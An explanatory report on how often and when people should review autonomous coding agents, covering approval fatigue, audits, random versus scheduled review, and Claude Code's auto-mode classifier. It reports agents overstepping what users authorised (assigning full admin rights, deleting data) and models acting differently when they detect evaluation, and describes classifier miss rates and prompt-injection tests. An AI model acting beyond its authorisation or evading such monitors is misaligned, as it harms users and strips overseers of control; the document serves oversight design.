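# How often people should re-review an autonomous AI agent, and what should trigger a review

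## What it means to review an agent, and three ways to schedule it

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions with little or no human direction between them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do, and for how long, before a person has to step in. Someone sets that limit when the agent starts work, and someone has to review it later because the model, the task and the systems around it all change. Deciding how often to review it, and what should trigger an earlier review, is a scheduling problem, and factories, regulators and arms inspectors faced versions of it long before there were AI agents.

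Suppose a small software firm runs one coding agent that takes 10,000 actions a month. It reads files, edits code, runs tests, installs packages and occasionally pushes a change to the firm's live systems. Ten of these actions are bad, meaning that a competent person who looked would have stopped them. For example, the agent might copy a password into a public folder or delete a database table that nobody had backed up. The figure of ten is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

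*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its models, found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) appeared irreversible. At that rate, about 80 of the 10,000 actions the firm's agent takes each month would be irreversible, though most of those would presumably be as harmless as the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because an AI model classified the calls and the sample covered many kinds of work besides coding.

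Agents now run for so long, and in such large numbers, that people cannot review everything they do. The same study measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's Codex, a similar product. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 agent-hours a day, which requires several agents working in parallel. Use outside OpenAI was much lighter.

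Human review has not kept up. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use voluntary disclosures from the leading AI developers to estimate that people review less than 0.01% of these companies' internal agent activity. At that rate, people at the firm in the example would review less than one action a month.

Rules that require a person's involvement are common but far from universal. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Half required additional human review of high-risk changes, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The developers were describing their own practice, and the sample was not meant to be representative, so the survey is weak evidence of what organisations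 require as policy.

### Approving, auditing and re-reviewing

People use the word "review" for three different activities, and a schedule that suits one of them may make little sense for another.

Per-action approval requires a person to approve each action, or each action of a given kind, before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) categorizes the ways people control agents and identifies runtime approval as the only category that pauses the agent for a human decision. That pause lets a person stop an irreversible action before it happens, which neither an audit nor a later decision about permissions can do.

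At ten seconds per action, approving all 10,000 would take about 28 hours a month, nearly all of it spent on file reads and test runs. The reviewer would also be subject to approval fatigue, the decline in attention as routine requests accumulate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users approve by reflex when they get too many prompts, but that too few prompts let irreversible damage through. Its compromise is to block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send only the rest to a person. If the firm required approval for only the 80 irreversible actions, a minute of careful review for each would take 80 minutes a month, provided that something could reliably identify those actions.

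A second limit of approval is that the approver usually sees only one action at a time, which more time would not fix. Reading a password file may be fine, and so may posting data to an outside address. The harm comes from doing one and then the other, and an approver who gets the two requests an hour apart may well approve both.

An after-the-fact audit, in which a person examines actions the agent has already taken, is more likely to spot such a sequence. It cannot prevent the actions it examines, but it can shorten the run of bad actions that follow and let the firm repair some of the damage. The firm can restore an earlier version of its code and change a leaked password, but it cannot recall an email from a customer's inbox. An audit also needs records, which is why the 20% figure for logging matters. Ordinary code review cannot replace an audit, because a command or a file read may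 leave no trace in the finished code. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, Wu and colleagues found that 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

Re-review is a fresh human decision on whether an agent should keep its present permissions, for example to push to live systems, read customer data or run overnight. A single decision can rule out a whole class of actions. If the firm takes away the agent's right to delete tables in the live database, none of next month's 10,000 actions can delete one, even if nobody is watching. Re-review does nothing about misuse of the remaining permissions or harm already done.

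A review is also easy to skip, because nothing in the daily work forces it. Permissions seem to widen through habit. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, and its data partly supports that. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they had not simply stopped watching. But the survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that autonomy follows risk. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security, explained only 2.1%. If a firm never re-reviews its agents, their permissions may therefore depend more on who set them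 up than on what the agents do.

### Fixed, triggered and random timing

Fixed-interval review follows a regular timetable, based on either the calendar or the agent's activity. For the example agent, a review every 1,000 actions means ten a month, or about one every three days. If the agent speeds up tenfold, a weekly review has ten times as much to cover, while a review every 1,000 actions happens ten times as often. The usual argument for fixed intervals is that they limit how long a fault can run before somebody looks, but a common objection is that anyone who knows the timetable can behave well when a review is due.

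Risk-triggered review starts when a signal appears, such as a dangerous command, an anomaly, an incident or a new version of the model. Some of the systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* apply the same idea to single actions, estimating the risk of each one and asking for approval only above a threshold. Triggers direct reviewers' limited attention to where trouble is most likely, but a problem the signal misses won't prompt a review.

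In randomized review, the reviewer chooses at random which times or actions to check and does not disclose them in advance. Advocates point out that the agent and the person running it can never be sure of going unchecked. But chance can leave long gaps between reviews, and in a stream of actions like the example agent's, nearly every random check finds something harmless.

Firms combine these approaches. The firm might re-review permissions every quarter, approve each deletion as it comes up, and audit a few random sessions each week.

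### What to measure

Suppose the firm uses an automatic screen to flag actions for its human reviewer. The screen's miss rate is the share of bad actions it fails to flag. If that rate is 20%, the screen flags eight of the ten bad actions. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. If that rate is 1%, the screen also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so the reviewer gets about 108 actions, eight of which are bad.

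The reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad actions put before the reviewer that the reviewer stops or reports. If it is 75%, the reviewer stops six of the eight. The screen and the person together then stop

(1 − miss rate) × catch rate = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

of all bad actions, or six in ten.

The false alarm rate does not appear in that formula, but it matters a great deal in practice, because even a small percentage of a very large number of harmless actions is a lot to read. If the rate rises from 1% to 5%, the same eight bad actions are among about 508 flagged actions. The reviewer then has nearly five times as much to read and finds something wrong less than 2% of the time, so the 75% is unlikely to hold.

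Catch rates are hard to measure because nobody has a list of the bad actions that reviewers missed. One remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do something similar and report how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals from agents. They warn that detection tests plausibly overstate performance in real use, since human reviewers and AI models both act differently when they suspect they are being tested.

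Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to its discovery. If the agent begins writing passwords into a shared log on the 3rd of the month and an auditor notices on the 17th, the delay is 14 days, or roughly 4,700 actions. Part of the delay is the wait for a review to begin, and part may be time spent in the reviewer's queue. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag around 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. After further automatic filtering, people read about 50 a week, almost always within a week of the activity. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reading them at that pace would take 100 weeks, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

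The last measure, the hazard rate of review, describes the schedule itself. It is the chance that a review comes in the next short period, given that none has come since the last one. If the firm reviews its agent every 30th day, the daily hazard rate is zero for 29 days and then jumps to 100%. If the firm instead decides at random each morning, with a one-in-30 chance of a review, the hazard rate is about 3.3% every day, however long ago the last review was. Both schedules average one review a month. Under risk-triggered review, the hazard rate stays low while nothing happens and rises sharply when a signal fires.

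### Reviewing to learn and reviewing to influence

The firm may review its agent to learn the agent's current state. The agent may have drifted, meaning that its behaviour or setting has changed enough to put the last review out of date. This kind of fault is present whether or not a reviewer is watching.

The firm may also review to influence a strategic party, meaning a person, firm or agent whose conduct depends on when it expects a check. In the example, this could be a developer who gives the agent broad permissions to save time and narrows them the day before the monthly review. It could also be the agent's supplier, or an outsider who hides instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

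The two purposes favour different schedules. A regular schedule is better for learning about accidental faults, as the firm's two monthly options show. If every review finds whatever is wrong at the time, and a fault is equally likely to start on any day, it will be found under the 30-day timetable after 15 days on average and never later than 30. Under the daily draw, finding it takes about 30 days on average, and there is a 36% chance of no review in the first 30 days. The random schedule is slower because its gaps are uneven, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

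The developer wants five days of overly broad permissions to finish a job. Under the timetable, the developer can start the morning after a review, then finish and clean up before the next one, so the reviews provide no deterrent. Under the daily draw, there is about a 16% chance that a review falls within the five days. Whether that is enough to deter anyone depends on what the developer stands to gain and what happens if they are caught.

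Reviews can only deter people who know they happen, so a firm that wants to influence behaviour should announce that it reviews at random but keep the dates secret. A firm that only wants to learn doesn't need to announce its reviews, and may see more ordinary behaviour if it doesn't. Triggers suit learning when the signal closely tracks the fault. Against a strategic party, they are useful only to the extent that the signal is hard to avoid. For example, a developer who knows that deletions trigger a review and data exports do not can be careful only with deletions.

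It is unclear whether an AI agent itself should count as one of the strategic parties. Pistillo and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which models recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. This is evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being watched, but weaker evidence that an agent would time its behaviour to a review schedule, which the operator can usually keep from it. A firm with one ordinary coding agent and no reason to suspect anyone involved could reasonably start with a regular schedule and a few triggers. The case for random timing is stronger when more people would gain from knowing the review date, and when the model is better at telling a review from ordinary work.

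## Claude Code's permission prompts and the fatigue of approving every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command that could change something, showing the command with a short description. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to run a project's test suite. The user can approve the command once, approve it along with future commands of the same form, or refuse it and add a note explaining why. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, mostly run without a prompt.

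If a user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system), Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command in every later session in the same project. A lasting change to permissions like this belongs in a re-review, but the user makes it in passing during other work.

Many users had already opted out of approval by the time Anthropic changed the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt by June 2026. Many of these rules cover any command that starts with the name of a language interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so such a rule exempts almost everything. About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command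 or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. From 14 August, new sessions on the individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which software decides which actions to block. Enterprise customers kept the old default for the time being.

### One dangerous command per session

Part of Anthropic's case for the change is an experiment that measured how often human approvers catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

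Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. The margin of error for the refusal rate is about two percentage points. The software behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

That decline is steep, but it explains less of the problem than the phrase "approval fatigue" suggests, because testers who had barely started still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. At the small firm in the example, reviewing every action would take 28 hours a month and, at the testers' average rate, stop one or two of the ten bad actions. A reviewer who stayed as fresh as the testers were at the start would still stop fewer than two.

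Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Those who got through 50 prompts in a session may have clicked quickly from the beginning, which would partly explain the 5%. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 prompts, or whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

There are other reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the results in the announcement of a change that they support. The testers were paid to work in a sandbox, and a developer whose own unsaved work is at risk has more reason to read the prompt, so the true catch rate could well be higher. It could also be lower, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which plausibly made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas some real ones are subtle. The 13.6% is therefore a poor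 estimate for any particular firm, but owning the code would have to make an enormous difference to raise the rate near the 75% that the firm might hope for from its reviewer.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if only one action in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single-action prompts, so the same population of users does push back when asked about something they have a view on. Most of those rejections are presumably about the design of the work rather than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans that users catch.

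### Neglect or a better form of supervision

In its earlier study of autonomy, Anthropic viewed people who stop approving each action more favourably. With experience, users let Claude Code run without approval about twice as often, but they also interrupt it nearly twice as often. Anthropic argues that these trends are consistent, because someone who approves each step can correct the agent at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt it, while someone who lets it run steps in when it goes wrong. Anthropic also advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

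The reasons people gave for interrupting only partly support this. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other three of the top five reasons were that the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not in the top five, though those reasons cover only about two-thirds of the total. The rise in interruptions is decent evidence that experienced users are watching, but much weaker evidence that they catch bad actions.

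It is also hard to say whether total human correction went up, because a new user who refuses a command at a prompt has corrected the agent, but that refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The most experienced users in the data, with 750 sessions, may also have differed from other users from the start. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so these users had averaged around five sessions a day.

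Moving from approval to monitoring is probably an improvement for work that a developer can undo, such as edits to code under version control. If approval catches about one dangerous command in seven, a user who gives it up loses little and can spend the time looking at what the agent has built. The argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, because a database deletion can finish before anyone can stop it. A fair comparison would need the share of harmful actions that each group of users stopped in time, which Anthropic did not measure.

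In the same study, Anthropic looked at how other companies' software uses its models and found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This is partly because approving each step gets harder as the steps multiply, but it is a little worrying that people are involved least often in the tasks that are hardest to check.

### Food inspectors, drug alerts and rare targets

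Restaurant inspections provide a longer record of how checking deteriorates over a working day. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed inspections by local health departments. The sample was 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 establishments in three states, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018). Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection risked running past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner places until later, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

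If the 3.15% drop compounds with each visit, an inspector cites about 12% fewer violations on the fifth visit of the day than on the first. That decline is much smaller than the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. Inspectors make only a few visits a day and finding violations is their main job, while a developer approves commands to get on with something else. Inspectors also find violations fairly often, and this seems to affect how they work. For each additional violation at one establishment, they cited 1.51% more at the next. A developer who has just seen 200 harmless commands has had no recent discovery to produce that effect.

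Rarity itself seems to make bad actions easier to miss. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Judging a command is a different task, so these numbers won't carry over, but the example firm's bad actions are ten times rarer still, at one in 1,000. If the effect does hold for commands, an automatic screen both cuts the amount of reading and, by removing harmless actions, makes bad ones less rare among those that remain. At the example firm, eight of the 108 flagged actions are bad, or about 7%.

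Hospital drug alerts are probably the closest parallel to permission prompts, because both interrupt a professional mid-task and take one click to dismiss. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two mechanisms that people often confuse. One is overload, when there is too much work and it takes effort to tell useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitization, when a person stops responding to an alert after seeing it many times. A lighter workload should help with overload, but may do little about desensitization if the same alert keeps coming back.

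*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compares the six months before and after Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its in-house record system with a commercial one in May 2015. Both systems warned doctors who prescribed two drugs that interact. Across 3,277 clinicians, interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and the share that clinicians accepted, by cancelling one of the drugs, fell from 30.7% to 6.2%.

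For the most severe interactions, acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4%, but it had been 100% only because the old system made those combinations impossible to prescribe. The medium-severity alerts are a fairer comparison, and their acceptance fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. More trivial warnings from the new system don't fully explain the drop, since acceptance also fell from 29.6% to 8.9% for one common pair, the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach drug omeprazole. Acceptance isn't the same as a correct decision, because a doctor may reasonably prescribe both drugs and monitor the patient.

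The committee responsible for the alerts suspected fatigue, so in March 2016 it stopped showing the least severe ones automatically, which gave Wright and colleagues a natural experiment. The number of interaction alerts halved, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the medium ones. Wright and colleagues conclude that fatigue cannot fully explain the collapse and that workflow probably matters more. The old system had warned doctors as soon as they selected a drug. The new one waited until they were signing their orders, showed all the warnings together, and let doctors override them all with one click.

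This seems right, but the test was weaker than it looks. Doctors also saw warnings about doses, allergies and pregnancy, so total medication alerts fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Wright and colleagues also suggest that doctors who have lost trust in a system may not regain it when the number of alerts drops. If that is true of coding agents too, a firm that starts with too many prompts may not be able to restore users' trust by reducing them later.

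### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If attention runs down with use, asking a person about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A guard, meaning a program that scores the risk of each action, either lets the action proceed or escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C and then gets worse:

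reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. By Turan's own labels, 83 of them were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. A dangerous action can get through if the guard fails to escalate it or a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating everything removes the first risk but maximizes the second. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who read all 125 actions would catch about 48% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who read only 80 would catch about 64% of the dangerous ones in that shorter queue,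 but the guard would have let others through unseen.

In the simulation itself, where results depend on where each dangerous action falls in the queue, harm was lowest at an escalation rate of 64%. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions (about 35 of the 83) got through, compared with 57% (about 47) when every action was escalated.

| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate with least harm | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
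|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real people. The simulated reviewer deteriorates so quickly that the benefit of reading less isn't surprising. Several other assumptions are also far from how people approve prompts in practice. The reviewer is perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at their best. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, so the rarity problem doesn't arise, and the reviewer never recovers with rest. The percentages aren't useful as forecasts, nor is the 64% useful as a target.

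The model is more useful for estimating the effect of a single extra prompt. Suppose the firm's reviewer is past capacity, their reliability is still falling with each prompt, and two bad actions are later in the queue. Adding a routine edit with a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad gains at most 0.001 expected catches. It also lowers the reviewer's reliability on each of the two bad actions by two percentage points, which loses 0.04 expected catches, 40 times as many. That prompt would be worth sending only if the slope were much flatter than Turan's.

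Deciding which prompts are worth sending is harder than the arithmetic implies, because people disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a firm has to define a bad action before it can measure a catch rate.

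Some field evidence suggests a capacity limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

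The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done a fairly fixed amount of careful reading and approved most of the additional pull requests without comment.

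That interpretation could be wrong, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add. Developers also didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not cluster after AI-written changes. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Over the same period, automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and it may have caught some problems that people no longer looked for. The review figures are trends at one company with no comparison group, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

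### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The decline described so far depends on hours or workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it also builds up over the longer term. The more work an agent does, the less a person practises the skills needed to judge it and the less they know about the current state of the work, so they are poorly prepared to step in when a rare failure comes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, approvals from tired reviewers could teach agents to produce confident, easily skimmed output that makes careful review even less likely.

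Much of the position paper's evidence comes from older research on automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. It doesn't measure how an agent overseer's catch rate changes over months. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is some evidence against a simple decline in oversight, but it doesn't rule one out, because a person can keep intervening while getting worse at judging when to.

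The main objection is that the problem lies in the tools, and that clearer explanations and better logs would give overseers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they reply that explanations take attention to read, can be wrong, and can make people too trusting. They also say that no interface can fully deal with the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise the user lacks.

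The hospital study gives the objection more support than Mitchell and colleagues allow. Acceptance of warnings about the same drug pairs fell sharply when the hospital changed the number of warnings and how and when they appeared. If a bad layout can cause part of that drop, a good one can presumably prevent it, although Wright and colleagues did not test a repaired version. Users' willingness to reject plans also suggests that the form of the question matters a lot.

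AI review tools are a less promising way to help reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that maintainers of open-source projects handled about 10% more pull requests after adopting GitHub's AI reviewer, with about 14% more comments on each. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and likewise found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of high volume. The survey results are correlations, and some people probably adopt AI review because they are already overwhelmed.

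### Caps, rotation, plans and planted faults

The most direct response to fatigue is to limit how much one person reviews in a day. NACCHO's *The Impact of Food Safety Inspectors’ Schedules and Violations*, a summary by the US association of local health departments, relays a recommendation to limit inspectors to one or two visits a day. The Counter, a news site about food, reports an estimate that inspectors would cite 9.9% more violations without the effects of the daily schedule. Both are extrapolations, because Ibanez and Toffel observed existing schedules and did not test a cap.

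A cap on approvals also needs a rule for the actions above it. If the agent has to wait until the next day, the cap is safe but delays work. If the extra actions go ahead, the firm is choosing to escalate fewer actions and needs to pick the right ones. For the example firm, 108 flagged actions a month is about five per working day, which seems manageable under almost any cap, but a false alarm rate of 5% would raise that to about 24 a day. A cap also wouldn't improve the catch rate on early prompts, which was only 17% in Anthropic's experiment.

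Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shared shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between overseeing an agent and doing the same work without one. This rotation maintains skill as well as attention. However, the evidence that it would improve agent oversight is indirect, and they don't estimate how much it would raise the catch rate. A reviewer who takes over partway through a task may miss a harmful sequence because a colleague approved its first step, and a small firm may have only one person qualified to judge.

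Reviewing plans has better evidence behind it (the 39% rejection rate) than reviewing single commands, and it lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together. But the agent may depart from the plan. A user might approve "clear out the old test data" with no way of knowing that the eventual command will target the live database. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Plan approval therefore works better alongside a separate check on irreversible commands than as a replacement for one.

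Mitchell and colleagues also favour batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the user examines all the changes together. The user again has the advantage of context, and sees actual changes instead of intentions, but the review comes too late to prevent anything irreversible. The Boston hospital's new system also presented warnings in a batch, and doctors could dismiss them all at once. To avoid this, a batch should probably require a separate decision on each risky item.

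To learn whether its reviewers are catching anything, a firm needs to plant faults, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. None of the remedies above measures this. Anthropic's experiment planted one fault per person. Its method is sensible to copy because it changes only the text of a prompt, so approving the planted fault does no harm.

The main difficulty is planting enough faults to measure the reviewer's catch rate precisely. If the firm plants 20 faults and the reviewer catches 15, the estimate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. With 100 plants and 75 catches, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%, but 100 plants a month would nearly double the work of a reviewer who normally sees 108 flagged actions. Planting 20 a month and combining the results over several months is more realistic, though the firm would be slow to notice a change in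 the catch rate.

Planting bad actions also affects the reviewer performance it is meant to measure. Adding 20 to the firm's 108 flagged actions raises the share of bad ones from about 7% to 22%. If people miss bad actions partly because they are rare, reviewers should catch more of them while the planting continues, but the measured detection rate will be too high for periods without it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted actions that look unlike real faults. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in such ways is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to evaluate performance, which would give staff a reason to look for planted actions instead of judging each action.

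They suggest using missed plants to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A firm could also use a miss to decide what to audit. A miss casts doubt on whatever the reviewer has approved since last catching a plant, though it isn't evidence against the agent. A second person could start by checking those approvals.

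## Claude Code's auto mode and review triggered by risk

Auto mode is a form of risk-triggered review. Software screens the agent's actions as they come up, and a person usually hears only about those it blocks. Auto mode became the default on the individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs, which are started by a script, still begin in the older manual mode. In that mode, the agent cannot take an action that needs approval unless someone has arranged the approval in advance.

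### From a proposed action to a human decision

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation page, auto mode runs its checks in a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules. These rules can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt every time, and auto mode mostly follows them. But it sets aside very broad permissions, such as the rules covering every Python command that so many users had written, because they would let the riskiest commands run without being screened.

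Auto mode lets most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without screening. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this is because reading changes nothing and users can review edits through version control.

Most of the remaining actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block each one. These actions include most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier has a long list of actions to block by default, such as irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, sending confidential data to outside services, disabling security checks and changing live systems.

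The classifier also has to judge what the user agreed to. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and permission to overwrite a project's shared history has to name the branch. Users can also tighten the rules in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block every push until they lift the restriction.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic removed these so that text from the agent or a hostile web page couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier therefore has less context, but it did better on Anthropic's test cases without the extra text.

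In the March design, the check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the decision is to block, the second stage reasons through the same material and can reverse that decision.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. The user gets a notification and can approve the action for a retry, but the agent does not wait for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

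An unattended run has nobody to hand control back to. In March, Anthropic's design ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Someone who leaves an agent in auto mode overnight may therefore learn about repeated blocks only by reading the record in the morning.

Blocking an action also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. In its August announcement, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this, but whether the agent should be able to assign such roles at all is a question for a re-review, which someone has to decide to hold.

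### How well the screen performs

In Anthropic's August experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six commands that it allowed.

Those numbers suggest a person would have added little as a second check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for most of the overlap.

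The March figures come from more realistic material. The false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The miss rate was 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

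The miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August are not a good measure of progress, because the August commands were clearly dangerous and the March ones often were not. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, provides better evidence. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

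In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. They attribute the gap to the different workload.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have worked on more sensitive systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode's would be lower if its sessions attracted more trivial flags.

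Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 scenarios in which content the agent read contained hostile instructions, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

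Anthropic's August announcement reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one block. It does not report how many of those blocks were correct, and it does not update the 0.4% false alarm rate.

### Similar screens at Cursor and OpenAI

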